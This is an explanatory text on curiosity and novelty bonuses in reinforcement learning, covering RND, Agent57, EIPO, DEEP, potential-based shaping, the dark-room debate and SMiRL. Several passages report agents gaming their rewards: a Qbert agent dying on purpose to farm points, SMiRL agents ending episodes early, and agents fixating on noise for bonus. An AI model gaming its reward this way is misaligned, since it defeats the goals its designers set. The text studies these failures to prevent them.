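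### Letting the bonus continue past "game over"

Burda and colleagues argue in the RND paper that bonus returns should continue past "game over", even when the agent also has a task reward. In their example, Alice attempts a difficult manoeuvre to reach a suspected secret room. If she fails, the game ends, but she can play again, so her real loss is the time it takes to replay the familiar opening.

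Suppose the manoeuvre succeeds 20% of the time and the secret room is worth 20 in future bonuses. Staying where Alice is is worth 5, and starting again is worth 4. If returns stop at "game over", the attempt is worth 0.2 × 20 = 4, so she should stay put. If they continue, it is worth 4 + 0.8 × 4 = 7.2, so she should attempt the manoeuvre.

In Montezuma's Revenge without any task reward, RND agents found more rooms when their bonus returns continued past "game over". They found the most with a discount factor of 0.999, and one of those runs reached 21 rooms.

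### Dying on purpose for the task reward

If task returns also continue past "game over", the agent can collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat. Suppose a reward of 1 lies 20 steps from the start, while a full game takes 400 steps and earns 10. Without discounting, the short cycle averages 0.05 per step and the full game 0.025. If task returns stop at the end of each game, dying early earns 1 and finishing the game earns 10, so the agent should keep playing.

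The RND paper describes this exploit only as a possibility, but Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, observed something close to it in the Atari game Qbert. They used an evolution strategy, which tries many random variations of a policy network and combines the ones that score best. Each episode included several lives, so losing one did not end it. One agent learned to jump off the platform when an enemy was nearby, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra one, so the agent repeated the cycle instead of completing the level. The agent had no curiosity bonus, so the game score alone made repeated death worthwhile.

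Programmers can also accidentally let task returns continue past the end of an episode. An OpenAI post describes such a bug in the RND code, which the researchers noticed only because the task's value estimates looked suspiciously periodic. The post doesn't report that the agent died on purpose.

### Two value estimates

Burda and colleagues wanted bonus returns to continue past "game over" and task returns to stop there. Because the total return is the sum of the two, their agent learns a separate value estimate for each and adds them:

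V(s) = V_task(s) + V_bonus(s)

At "game over", the target for V_task is the last task reward alone. The target for V_bonus also includes the discounted bonus value of the next game's first state.

In Montezuma's Revenge, agents with this combination explored more rooms than agents whose returns both stopped at "game over", but their average scores were similar. The gain in rooms was smaller than in the tests without a task reward. The researchers suggest the task reward was already preserving useful behaviour.

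The separate estimates did not help by themselves. When both returns stopped at "game over", an agent with one combined estimate did slightly better than an agent with two. The extra rooms therefore seem to come from letting the bonus continue past "game over".

Estimating the value of the task reward and the bonus separately also allows a different discount factor for each. Raising the task's factor from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved performance, but then raising the bonus's factor as well made it worse. In the tests without a task reward, the higher factor had instead helped the agent find more rooms. The difference may be partly due to chance, since the researchers got very different results when they repeated their best setting with new random seeds.

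### How β lengthens or shortens episodes

Designers can also change the sign of a bonus directly. The reachability bonus is α(β − C), where C is the similarity to the episode's memory, and the offset β determines whether the agent gets a negative bonus for a familiar place.

With β = 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.99, staying in a completely familiar place forever is worth −50α, so an agent that can't reach anything new does better by ending the episode. With β = 1, the bonus is never negative, so the agent gains nothing by dying. If every episode has the same fixed length, changing β shifts every policy's total by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best.

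Savinov and colleagues found that β = 0.5 worked well for episodes of fixed length and that β = 1 was better when the length could vary. They used β = 1 for the ant, so its bonus rewarded survival as well as exploration. This is why they needed the comparison with a constant reward.

The right offset also depends on whether the episode ends in success or failure, because a single offset can't both encourage an agent to finish its task quickly and discourage it from dying. In the researchers' Doom maze, reaching the goal ended the episode, yet they used β = 0.5 and the agent learned to reach the goal every time. Since α was 1, an agent with β = 1 that kept finding new places could have earned up to 1 per step by putting off the goal, which was worth 5 after scaling.

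### Time limits are not deaths

Many simulators stop an episode after a fixed number of steps even though nothing has gone wrong. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) argue that if this limit is part of the task, the agent needs to know how much time is left. In their example, an agent can wait and get no reward, or jump and get a reward of 1 but then lose 1 at every later step. The best plan is to jump at the last moment, which an agent can't learn if it doesn't know how much time is left.

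If a time limit exists only to make training easier, the agent should value the last state as though the episode had continued. Pardo and colleagues trained a Hopper agent this way on 200-step episodes, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps. In another test, with 300-step episodes, an agent that couldn't see how much time was left and didn't discount future rewards learned to stay in place and collect the task's reward for being alive.

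Later studies of simulated walking also support treating time limits separately from real endings. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant improvements, especially for two robots that often reached the limit. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the change raised total reward by about 10% to 20%.

An algorithm can therefore treat the end of an episode in three ways:

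| Treatment | Target for the last step's value |
|---|---|
| Final ending | r |
| Restart, as in RND's bonus returns | r + γV(first state of the next episode) |
| Interruption, as in Pardo and colleagues' method | r + γV(last state reached) |

The choice between the restart rule and the interruption rule could matter for a curious agent. If a time limit stops the agent at the edge of unexplored territory, the restart rule lowers the value of that place because it treats the familiar beginning as the next state, while the interruption rule still counts the value of the unexplored territory. Pardo and colleagues tested only task rewards, so their results don't show which rule is better for a novelty bonus.

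### Learning what an ending is worth

The sign of the reward causes the same problem in adversarial imitation learning. Kostrikov and colleagues show that it can make an agent go in circles. In their example, an expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where the episode ends. Another agent goes back from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing. A discriminator trained on these two paths gives a reward of about 0.69 for moving from state 1 to state 2, about 1.10 for reaching the goal and almost nothing for going back. With γ = 0.99, the expert's path earns 1.78 and the path with the loop earns 2.44.

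Using log D as the reward causes the opposite problem. It is always negative, so it encourages the agent to end the episode early. A third formula can give positive or negative rewards, but they tend to be negative early in training, when the discriminator can easily recognise the agent.

Kostrikov and colleagues' solution is to stop assuming that an ending is worth zero. They add a special state that the agent enters when the episode ends, and the discriminator learns a reward for it, r_end. The return from the last step is then

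r_last + γ · r_end / (1 − γ)

They tested this with 600 human demonstrations on a simulated robot arm that had to reach or push blocks as quickly as possible. An agent with the always-positive reward and no special end state failed completely, while their full method quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations.

A curious agent can't use this solution directly because it has no demonstrations that show whether an ending is desirable. It could calculate a novelty bonus for the special state, but that state never changes, so the bonus would soon fade to zero and the ending would again be worth nothing.

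## How can a bonus be kept from overwhelming the task?

A designer can keep a bonus from overwhelming the task by adjusting its weight during training, training a separate policy on the task reward alone, or rewarding changes in a quantity instead of its level. The third approach provably doesn't change which final policy is best, but the agent may still not explore well enough to find that policy.

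### Why no single weight suits every task

The weight β in the combined reward has to be large enough to draw an agent away from a known, mediocre reward, but too small to draw it away from the best one. Suppose that in each episode of one game, an agent can either earn a known task reward of 1 or explore for a total bonus of 20. It explores only if β is above 0.05. In another game, the known reward of 1 is the best available, and a television offers a total bonus of 40 per episode. The agent keeps to the task in that game only if β is below 0.025, so no single weight works in both games.

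The best weight can also change during training. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, point out that an agent may need to explore at first and later gain more from practising what it has found. They built a small grid world where the agent earned +1 for every step at a spot near the top, while objects appeared at random positions along a corridor at the bottom. The changing positions kept producing an RND bonus, and the RND agent earned less task reward than PPO without a bonus.

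Designers usually pick β by trying several values. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues did this for four bonuses in Montezuma's Revenge (*On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, 2021). The best β was 0.1 for pseudo-counts from PixelCNN, 0.005 for ICM and 0.00005 for RND. Much of this 2,000-fold range probably comes from differences in the size of the raw bonuses, so designers can't assume that a β that works for one bonus will work for another.

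Small changes in a bonus's weight can matter too. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, 0.03 was the best weight tested, and at 0.1 both agents in a follow-up test collapsed. But a bonus can be useful even when it is smaller than the task's penalty. In tasks with a penalty, agents without a bonus never reached the goal in 20 million steps, while agents with a NovelD bonus only 0.3 times the size of the penalty reached it.

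Designers can't infer the right weight from how hard a game is to explore, either. Researchers class Jamesbond as easy to explore, yet Chen and colleagues found that RND did better there with a high weight than with a low one. A weight that made the bonus about as large as the task reward helped a lot in Jamesbond but hurt in Yars' Revenge. According to *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), designers still typically tune the weight, β, by hand and keep it fixed.

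### Do gains in Montezuma's Revenge carry over?

Ali Taïga and colleagues tested whether bonuses that work in Montezuma's Revenge also help in other games. They added each bonus to Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, and trained it on 60 Atari games with sticky actions. For comparison, they also trained Rainbow without a bonus, using either ε-greedy exploration or NoisyNets, which explores by adding noise to the network's weights.

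After 200 million frames of Montezuma's Revenge, RND and two kinds of pseudo-count averaged close to 5,000 points, far above ε-greedy. In six other games with sparse rewards, the bonuses made no visible difference, except in Gravitar, where ε-greedy clearly beat them. Across all 60 games, the bonuses raised scores in a few and lowered them by a similar amount in others. Only NoisyNets seemed to improve on ε-greedy overall.

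The table shows some of the larger differences after 50 million frames. CTS is a simpler density model for pseudo-counts.

| Game | ε-greedy | RND | CTS | ICM | NoisyNets |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 553 | 2,790 | 2,550 | 1,161 | 2,493 |
| Seaquest | 4,916 | 5,037 | 19,228 | 3,332 | 4,433 |
| Private Eye | 128 | 320 | 949 | 12,156 | 96 |
| Chopper Command | 6,438 | 2,087 | 6,505 | 5,840 | 5,589 |
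| Robotank | 62 | 62 | 5 | 61 | 64 |

One possible explanation is that the researchers had tuned the weights on Montezuma's Revenge, which favours a lot of exploration. They therefore retuned CTS and RND on five other games, but the overall result didn't change. Training for a billion frames didn't help in the hard games either, apart from RND in Montezuma's Revenge.

The tests may still understate what a complete system can do. In an earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), the researchers note that they used only RND's bonus, without other techniques that had been critical to its original score. Rainbow also replays surprising experiences more often, which may already provide some of a bonus's benefit. But Chen and colleagues got similar results with PPO. Across 61 Atari games, an agent with RND had a 49% chance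 of outscoring one without a bonus.

### Agent57: choosing among weights

An agent can try many bonus weights and keep using those that earn the most task reward. In *Agent57*, Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) gave their agent 32 policies, each with its own bonus weight βⱼ and discount factor γⱼ. The policies that explore more give less weight to distant rewards. Never Give Up, which Agent57 builds on, trained a similar family of policies but gave each one the same share of the episodes.

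Agent57 uses a bandit algorithm to choose a policy at the start of each episode, balancing policies that have earned high reward against those it has rarely tried. The bandit's reward is the episode's total task reward, without the bonus. It uses only the last 160 episodes, because a policy's results change as the agent learns, and in half of the training episodes it picks a policy at random. If a large bonus weight leads the agent to spend its episodes in front of a television, the bandit will usually choose that weight less often.

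Like the RND agent, Agent57 learns separate values for the task reward and the bonus, but it multiplies the bonus value by a weight, βⱼ, before adding the two. Never Give Up used one network for both, which could make it unstable when the two rewards differed greatly in size or frequency.

Agent57 was the first agent to exceed the standard human score in all 57 games of a common Atari benchmark. Its adaptive weighting was only part of the reason, because the researchers also raised the discount factors and trained the network's memory on longer sequences. The result also required a lot of play. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* reports that Agent57 averaged 3,094 points in Alien after 1 billion frames and 252,890 after 90 billion. The successor introduced in that paper reached 41,049 after 200 million frames.

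The bandit can't help until some policy earns a task reward, because if every episode returns zero, the results provide no evidence that one weight is better than another.

### EIPO: making the task a constraint

Chen and colleagues treat the task reward as a requirement. Their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), looks for the policy with the highest combined return among those that earn as much task reward as the best task policy. If J_task is the expected task return, the constraint is

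J_task(π_mixed) = max J_task(π)

EIPO enforces this with a multiplier, α, which changes the reward for the mixed policy to

r = (1 + α) r_task + r_bonus

Raising α from 0 to 9 therefore cuts the bonus's relative weight to a tenth.

Nobody knows the best possible task return in advance, so EIPO trains a second policy on the task reward alone and compares the mixed policy against it. The two policies take turns collecting data. If the mixed policy earns less task reward than the task-only policy, α rises and the bonus counts for less, and α falls if the mixed policy earns more.

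In the small grid world, α fell for about the first 500,000 steps, levelled off as the agent found the task reward, and then rose. In most Atari games it also rose over training, which fits the common practice of gradually reducing the bonus. But in Carnival, α fell near the end as the score jumped, so a fixed schedule would have reduced exploration at the wrong time.

EIPO with RND had a 65% chance of outscoring PPO without a bonus, averaged over the 61 games, and a 59% chance of outscoring RND with a steadily shrinking bonus weight. In games where RND already helped, EIPO's average was close to that of RND with normalised task rewards, and the wide confidence intervals overlapped almost completely. EIPO therefore seems to prevent harm in easy games without losing the gains in hard ones. The improvements were less consistent when ICM replaced RND.

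The constraint is only as strict as the second policy is good at the task. If neither policy has found any task reward, the mixed policy already satisfies the constraint, which then doesn't stop it from watching a television to collect the bonus.

### Separate policies for exploring and for the task

Whitney and colleagues remove the bonus from the task policy's reward altogether. Their method, Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies (DEEP), trains one policy only on the task reward and another only on a count-based bonus. During training, the agent chooses actions by multiplying their probabilities:

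p(a | s) ∝ π_task(a | s) · π_explore(a | s)

Suppose the task policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the exploration policy gives them 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60. Multiplying the two probabilities for each action and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives 0.40, 0.43 and 0.17. The agent often tries the second action, which has a moderate probability under both policies, and much less often the third, which has a high probability only under the exploration policy. In Decoupled RL, by contrast, a single policy trained on the combined reward collects the data.

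The researchers tested DEEP on four simulated control tasks and a harder version of each, with sparse rewards and fewer helpful starting positions. They compared it with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that explores by keeping its actions fairly random. Adding the bonus directly to SAC's reward hurt performance in two of the four original tasks. In the harder versions, it helped in two and hurt in two. DEEP did about as well as SAC or better in all eight tasks.

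An agent that learned a separate value function for each reward but trained a single policy on their sum never did better than one with an ordinary bonus. DEEP also updates its exploration policy faster than an ordinary agent does, so some of its advantage may come from the faster updates rather than from separate policies.

In a simulated hallway with a reward of at most 0.1 near the start and 1.0 at the far end, SAC stayed with the nearby reward, while DEEP went on to reach the larger one. But when the only goal was a tiny area close to the start, SAC found it sooner than DEEP because its random movements kept it nearby.

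As with Decoupled RL, a misdirected exploration policy can still collect poor data, such as many examples of watching static.

### Rewarding changes instead of levels

Another approach lets the agent collect a bonus for entering an interesting place but makes it pay when it leaves. The designer gives every state a potential, Φ, and rewards the change:

r_bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that a bonus of this form, called potential-based shaping, leaves the best policies for the task unchanged.

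Suppose a television has a potential of 0.9 and the room next to it 0.1, with γ = 0.99. The agent's rewards are then:

| Move | Calculation | Bonus |
|---|---|---:|
| Enter from the room | 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.1 | 0.791 |
| Stay at the television | 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.9 | −0.009 |
| Return to the room | 0.99 × 0.1 − 0.9 | −0.801 |
| Stay in the room | 0.99 × 0.1 − 0.1 | −0.001 |

Returning cancels the gain from entering. If the agent never returns, the small penalties for continuing to watch have a discounted total of 0.891, so its total bonus is 0.791 − 0.891 = −0.1. Staying in the room forever also gives −0.1, so the bonus provides no lasting reason to watch. If the bonus were the potential itself, watching forever would be worth 90 and staying in the room only 10.

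The totals match because the potentials in the middle cancel. Over an episode of N steps, the discounted bonus is

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

In a task that never ends, the first term shrinks to zero. In a 100-step episode, however, the agent would earn about 0.29 more by finishing at the television than in the room. Designers can prevent this by setting the potential to zero at the end of every episode.

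The original proof covers potentials that depend only on the current state, but novelty also depends on what the agent has seen before. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) extends the proof to a wider class of bonuses and introduces PBIM, a way to convert existing ones. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) explains that PBIM in effect subtracts everything the agent has earned from the bonus at the last step of an episode. Ignoring discounting, an agent that collects bonuses of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 loses 1 at the end. The proof applies only if the bonus doesn't depend on the agent's future actions.

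In two grid-world tasks, PBIM kept agents from settling on a worse policy and could speed up training. A later extension, *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), proves that an agent that has reached an optimal policy cannot exploit a bonus converted in this way.

### The value of knowing and the value of being there

In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell object to taking the whole bonus back at the end of an episode, because what an agent has learned is still useful in the next one. They use a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), which treats the agent's whole history as part of its state. The best policy in a BAMDP is the best way to learn and act when the agent knows only which environments are likely.

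In one example, a caterpillar lives on a weed, where eating gives a reward of 21 per step. Moving to a nearby bush gives a reward of −5. There is a 10% chance that eating at the bush gives 150 per step, and otherwise it gives nothing. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, staying on the weed is worth 420, while trying the bush and returning if it is empty is worth about 600. A learner that ignores its ability to change its plan assumes it would stay at the bush even if the bush were empty. It values that plan at only 280, so it never tries the bush.

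The framework splits the value of being in state s with history h into two parts:

V(s, h) = [V(s, h) − V(s, h₀)] + V(s, h₀)

Here h₀ is the agent's initial knowledge. The part in brackets is the value of information, which measures how much the agent's experience has raised its expected return. The last term, which the paper calls the value of opportunity, is the value of the physical state to an agent that has learned nothing yet. Bonuses for novelty or prediction error are meant to indicate the value of information, while a bonus for getting closer to a visible goal indicates the value of opportunity.

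The paper defines reward hacking as settling on final behaviour that maximises the combined reward at the expense of the real reward. This is narrower than exploiting a bonus. An agent that watches static for most of its training but eventually leaves has exploited the bonus without hacking the reward in this sense.

### What the theorems guarantee

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell let the potential depend on the agent's history:

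r_bonus = γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁)

Their first theorem concerns meta-learning, where an outer algorithm searches for a learning algorithm that does well across many environments. If only the outer algorithm receives the bonus, and the bonus has this form, the best learning algorithm with the bonus is also the best without it. The theorem also shows that any bonus without this form changes which learning algorithm is best in at least one problem.

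This form isn't enough for an ordinary agent that learns one task. For example, if the potential is the latest prediction error, it jumps whenever the agent looks at a television, and an episode that ends at that moment earns more. The second theorem therefore requires a potential that has an upper limit and never falls during training. With such a potential, late enough in training, any policy that maximises the combined return comes as close as desired to the best possible task return.

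Suppose the potential is the number of rooms the agent has ever found, out of 20. When the agent has found nine rooms, finding the tenth gives a bonus of 0.99 × 10 − 9 = 0.9, while a step without a discovery gives −0.09. Once the agent has found every room, each step gives −0.2 whatever it does, so the bonus no longer favours any policy. More generally, a potential that rises from 0 to 1 can increase by 0.01 or more at most 100 times. After the last such increase, the bonus can give the chosen policy only a tiny unfair advantage.

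The proof assumes that all episodes have the same length. Otherwise, an agent could avoid the constant penalty by ending its episodes early. To prevent this, the paper adds up the bonuses for the missing steps and gives the agent the total at the last step.

### Tests with bandits and Mountain Car

The meta-learning experiment used two slot-machine arms, one paying out 90% of the time and the other 10%. The agent had ten pulls to find and use the better arm. The bonus was based on how often the agent pulled the first arm that had paid out. When the outer algorithm received this count directly, it settled on an agent that stuck too firmly to its first winner. If an agent picks arms at random until one pays, that arm is the worse one 10% of the time. When the same count served as a potential, the outer algorithm learned faster than without a bonus and still reached the best strategy.

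In Mountain Car, a car loses 1 point per step until it reaches a flag on a hill, for up to 200 steps. It has to climb the opposite slope first to gain speed. The researchers trained PPO with three bonuses based on the car's distance from the bottom of the valley:

| Bonus | Result over ten runs |
|---|---|
| Current distance, paid at every step | Climbed further early on, then avoided the flag to keep collecting |
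| Change in current distance | Didn't change the best policy, but didn't help learning |
| Change in the greatest distance so far | Reached the flag sooner than without a bonus |

The second bonus may have failed because the car lost reward whenever it rolled back down, which it must do to gain speed. The third bonus doesn't have this problem because the greatest distance the car has reached never falls. The first bonus might also have been harmless at a lower weight, since its effect on the best policy depends on scaling, according to the paper. The third preserves the best policy without this tuning.

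The researchers also converted a curiosity bonus in a world of eight states, two of which formed a noisy television. When the original bonus had a high weight, the agent watched television and earned almost no task reward. The converted bonus combined two potentials, one for unfamiliar states and one for the forward model's best accuracy so far on a fixed set of transitions. With it, the agent found the task reward faster than without a bonus. However, the researchers set the potential for unfamiliar states by hand. It was 0 at the start, 1 in the next three states, including the television, and 3 in the four states beyond, one of which held the reward. The result is therefore weak evidence that the conversion would work with a learned novelty estimate.

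### Why a safe bonus can still explore badly

A potential of zero everywhere satisfies both theorems, but it gives no bonus, so it doesn't help the agent explore. In Mountain Car, a bonus based on the change in current distance also preserved the best policy without helping the agent find it any faster.

If a potential depends only on the state, its bonuses add up to the same total for every policy in a task that never ends, so an agent with perfect value estimates would ignore them. The bonus can guide only an agent whose estimates are still wrong, such as one that has learned about the 0.791 for approaching the television but not yet about the penalties that follow. This delay in learning is what makes a useful bonus work, but it can also keep an agent at a television for a while.

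The second theorem also gives no limit on how long the potential might take to stop rising. It describes the policy with the highest combined return, which the agent may never find. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, RND had trouble finding the plan of saving keys for the last locked room, and converting the bonus would not have made that plan easier to find.

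## Would rewarding predictability work better?

Rewarding predictability works better in a world that keeps changing on its own, because the agent has to learn useful skills to keep things steady. It works worse in a world that changes little on its own, because the agent can earn the highest possible reward by standing in front of a blank wall.

### Turning the bonus round

An agent rewarded for predictability receives log p(x) at each step instead of −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability it had assigned to what it now observes. A screen of 200 random black-or-white pixels, which gave a surprise-seeking agent a reward of about 139 per step, now gives about −139. A blank wall that the agent predicts with certainty gives 0. The agent turns away from the screen, but it has just as strong a reason to stay at the wall, where it learns nothing that could raise its future return. Researchers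 call this the dark-room problem, a name that comes from theories of the brain.

### The dark-room problem in theories of the brain

According to the free-energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, living things act to keep their long-run surprise low. Free energy is an upper limit on surprise, and a brain could calculate this limit. Critics objected that a dark, silent room would hold few surprises, yet people and animals don't look for one and stay there.

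*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presents a disagreement between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark) as a conversation. Thornton argued that if surprise depends only on how often each sensation occurs, the free-energy principle implies that every creature should seek out the dark room. If surprise instead depends on how the creature interprets the world, he argued, a suitable interpretation can make any behaviour unsurprising, so the principle is true by definition.

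Friston answered that the entropy of the sensations alone, H(s), is low in a dark room, but that creatures minimise H(s | m), their average surprise relative to a model m shaped by evolution and experience. Suppose a creature's model gives darkness a probability of 1% and divides the other 99% equally among ten kinds of lit scene. Every moment in the dark then has a surprise of 4.6 nats, even though nothing changes, while a life spent moving among the lit scenes averages 2.3. Animals adapted to caves have a different model and stay in the dark.

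Thornton replied with a thought experiment about camera robots that minimise surprise at a football stadium. One robot's model predicts that images will look as they usually do, so it doesn't move. Another's model treats smooth areas of colour as improbable, so it wanders until it finds a tartan flag. The principle predicts what a robot will do only after someone has specified its model. Friston and colleagues did not settle this point. Clark accepted that the dark room doesn't attract creatures like us, but said that theorists still have to explain how we became that way.

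*The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) renewed the objection against predictive processing, a family of theories in which the mind's central aim is to minimise errors in its predictions. They argue that hunger doesn't explain why a creature would leave the room, because hunger predictably gets worse until the creature dies. The prospect of better predictions later doesn't explain everything either, since people also dance, ride rollercoasters and give to charity.

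The remaining reply is that people predict they won't stay in dark rooms. Sun and Firestone compare it to the psychologist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that such explanations are either false or flexible enough to fit any behaviour. A theorist could equally say that people give to charity because they predict they will do good deeds.

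Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, replied that brains make optimistic predictions, and that evidence can hardly change some of them. For example, the body keeps expecting normal blood sugar during a famine, which drives it to look for food. They consider the theory testable because the rest of an organism's behaviour has to follow once a researcher has specified the organism, its surroundings and its initial expectations.

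In a second reply, *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) argued that an agent has to learn how its world works to keep surprise low far into the future. The quantity it minimises, expected free energy, therefore includes a reward for information gain, and the agent leaves the room even though its errors rise at first. They conceded that this may not explain rollercoasters and poetry in detail.

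In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), Sun and Firestone answered both. They imagined adding a drip and a thermostat to the room, so that every bodily expectation comes true, and doubted that anyone would stay. Optimistic predictions could also include seeing friends and going on hikes, but then what counts as optimistic depends on what a person wants, and the theory was meant to replace desires. Predictions of bad outcomes should also be self-fulfilling. Someone who expects to drink too much tonight should feel driven to do it, yet people often ask their friends to stop them. Seth and colleagues also don't specify whether the long run is a day or a lifetime.

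The reply about expectations builds the answer into its assumptions, as is easy to see when designing an agent. If m is a fixed model of what the agent should expect, then log m(s) is a task reward written as probabilities. The agent leaves the dark room because the designer gave darkness a low score. This may describe what evolution did to animals, but it doesn't give designers a general-purpose bonus. The reply about information gain is more general, but it brings back a curiosity bonus and the difficulty of distinguishing information from noise.

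### SMiRL

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, built an agent whose expectations come only from the current episode. SMiRL stands for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning. The algorithm fits a simple probability distribution, p_θ, to the states seen so far, and rewards each new state s by its likelihood under that distribution:

r_bonus = log p_θ(s)

It then adds the new state and refits the distribution. The policy also receives the distribution's parameters, θ, and the number of steps so far, so the reward is a fixed function of the policy's input, as in SOFE.

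In Tetris, the distribution treats each square of the board separately:

r_bonus = Σᵢ [ sᵢ log θᵢ + (1 − sᵢ) log(1 − θᵢ) ]

Here sᵢ is 1 if square i holds a block and 0 if it is empty, and θᵢ is the fraction of the time it has held one. If a square has been empty 95% of the time, finding it empty again lowers the agent's reward by 0.05, and finding a block there lowers it by 3.0.

This bonus rewards sameness, which differs slightly from predictability. A forward model can perfectly predict a lamp that switches at every step. But in SMiRL's distribution, "on" and "off" each have a probability of one half, so the agent loses 0.69 in reward per step while the lamp keeps switching.

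Berseth and colleagues tested SMiRL on a small version of Tetris, with a 4-by-10 board and three-square pieces. It learned to play almost perfectly without losing, and matched an agent trained with a penalty for each loss. Agents with ICM and RND bonuses built increasingly varied block patterns instead of clearing rows, so their scores got worse during training. In two Doom scenarios, SMiRL reduced the damage from enemies' fireballs, while the novelty-seeking agents again got worse. SMiRL also taught a simulated humanoid to brace itself at the edge of a cliff, while novelty bonuses led it to jump off.

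SMiRL works in these environments because they keep changing even when the agent does nothing. Tetris pieces keep falling, so the board fills up unless the player clears rows. To measure this property, the researchers estimated the entropy of the states that RND, SMiRL and a random policy visited. The table shows how far each trained agent's entropy was from the random policy's. A negative sum means SMiRL lowered the entropy by more than RND raised it.

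| Environment | RND minus random | SMiRL minus random | Sum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Doom, DefendTheLine | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| Doom, TakeCover | −1.2 | −7.3 | −8.5 |
| Assault | 11.3 | −56.9 | −45.6 |
| Carnival | 20.4 | −23.1 | −2.7 |
| Gravitar | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

The last four rows are Atari games. Berseth and colleagues found no large negative sum in most of the Atari games they measured, so they expected SMiRL to do poorly on most of them. The measure doesn't help a designer choose a bonus in advance, because it requires training both agents first.

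SMiRL agents also exploited the way episodes end. In Doom they died as soon as possible, which returned them to a familiar starting view, and in Tetris, where the reward is never positive, they could lose quickly by stacking pieces in a single tower. The researchers made the Doom player invulnerable during training and let Tetris episodes continue after a loss. The good results in these games therefore come from agents that could not end an episode early by dying or losing.

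The researchers could also decide what the agent found familiar. When they put a pattern of blocks into the Tetris distribution before play, the agent tried to build that pattern. So an expectation that the designer supplies acts as a goal, much as critics of the free-energy principle suspected.

A low-surprise bonus can also supplement a task reward. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) added SMiRL to PPO in a simulation of energy pricing. Energy use became steadier than with PPO alone, and a SMiRL weight of about 0.12 worked best.

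### Each sign has its own trap

*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer et al., 2024) tested a bonus for surprise and a bonus for predictability in two simple worlds with no task reward. One was a maze where only the agent moved. The other contained butterflies that flew randomly until the agent caught them. The table also includes the worst case for each bonus.

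| World | Reward for high surprise | Reward for low surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Still maze | Explores and reaches the goal | Stands still |
| Large map with butterflies | Avoids the butterflies | Catches them |
| Worst case | Watches random static | Faces a blank wall |

Rewards for novelty and predictability don't have to cancel each other out if they cover different periods. In one of Berseth and colleagues' environments, enemies chase the agent until it finds a safe room behind doors that move between episodes. With SMiRL alone, the agent didn't explore enough to reach the room. With an added count-based bonus, it learned to search for the doors and accept more surprise early in the episode in return for much less later. The bonus rewarded the agent for visiting places that were new over all of training, whereas SMiRL measured surprise within one episode.

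### Information capture

An agent with a limited view can keep its observations predictable by looking away. Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Information is Power*, therefore based the reward on the agent's beliefs about the whole environment, including the parts it can't see. Their method, Intrinsic Control via Information Capture (IC2), trains a world model that produces a belief qₜ(z) about the hidden state z at each step. It also keeps the average belief over the episode so far, q̄(z). They compared several rewards:

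- Certainty: E[log qₜ(z)], which is highest when the agent knows the current state.
- Niche creation: E[log q̄(z)], which is highest when the agent is certain and the state stays the same.
- State information gain: how far the latest observation moves the belief from what the model predicted.
- IC2: E[log q̄(z) − log qₜ(z)], which equals −KL(qₜ ‖ q̄) and is highest when the belief doesn't change.

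Suppose a particle jumps to one of ten places at random at every step unless the agent tags it, which stops it permanently. The table gives the long-run average reward per step.

| Behaviour | Certainty | Niche creation | Information gain | IC2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Never look | −2.3 | −2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Watch the particle | 0 | −2.3 | 2.3 | −2.3 |
| Tag the particle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Tagging is the single best choice only under niche creation. Information gain favours watching, because the agent learns where the particle is after each jump. This knowledge is about the current state, not how the environment works, so there is always more to learn.

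The researchers tested the rewards in a world with an empty room beside a room of moving particles. The IC2 agent found the particles and stopped them. The agent rewarded for information gain only watched them, and an agent using SMiRL on raw observations often hid in the empty room. In a Doom arena, the agent rewarded for information gain kept a nearby monster in the centre of its view, much like an agent in front of a television, while the IC2 agent turned and shot the monsters.

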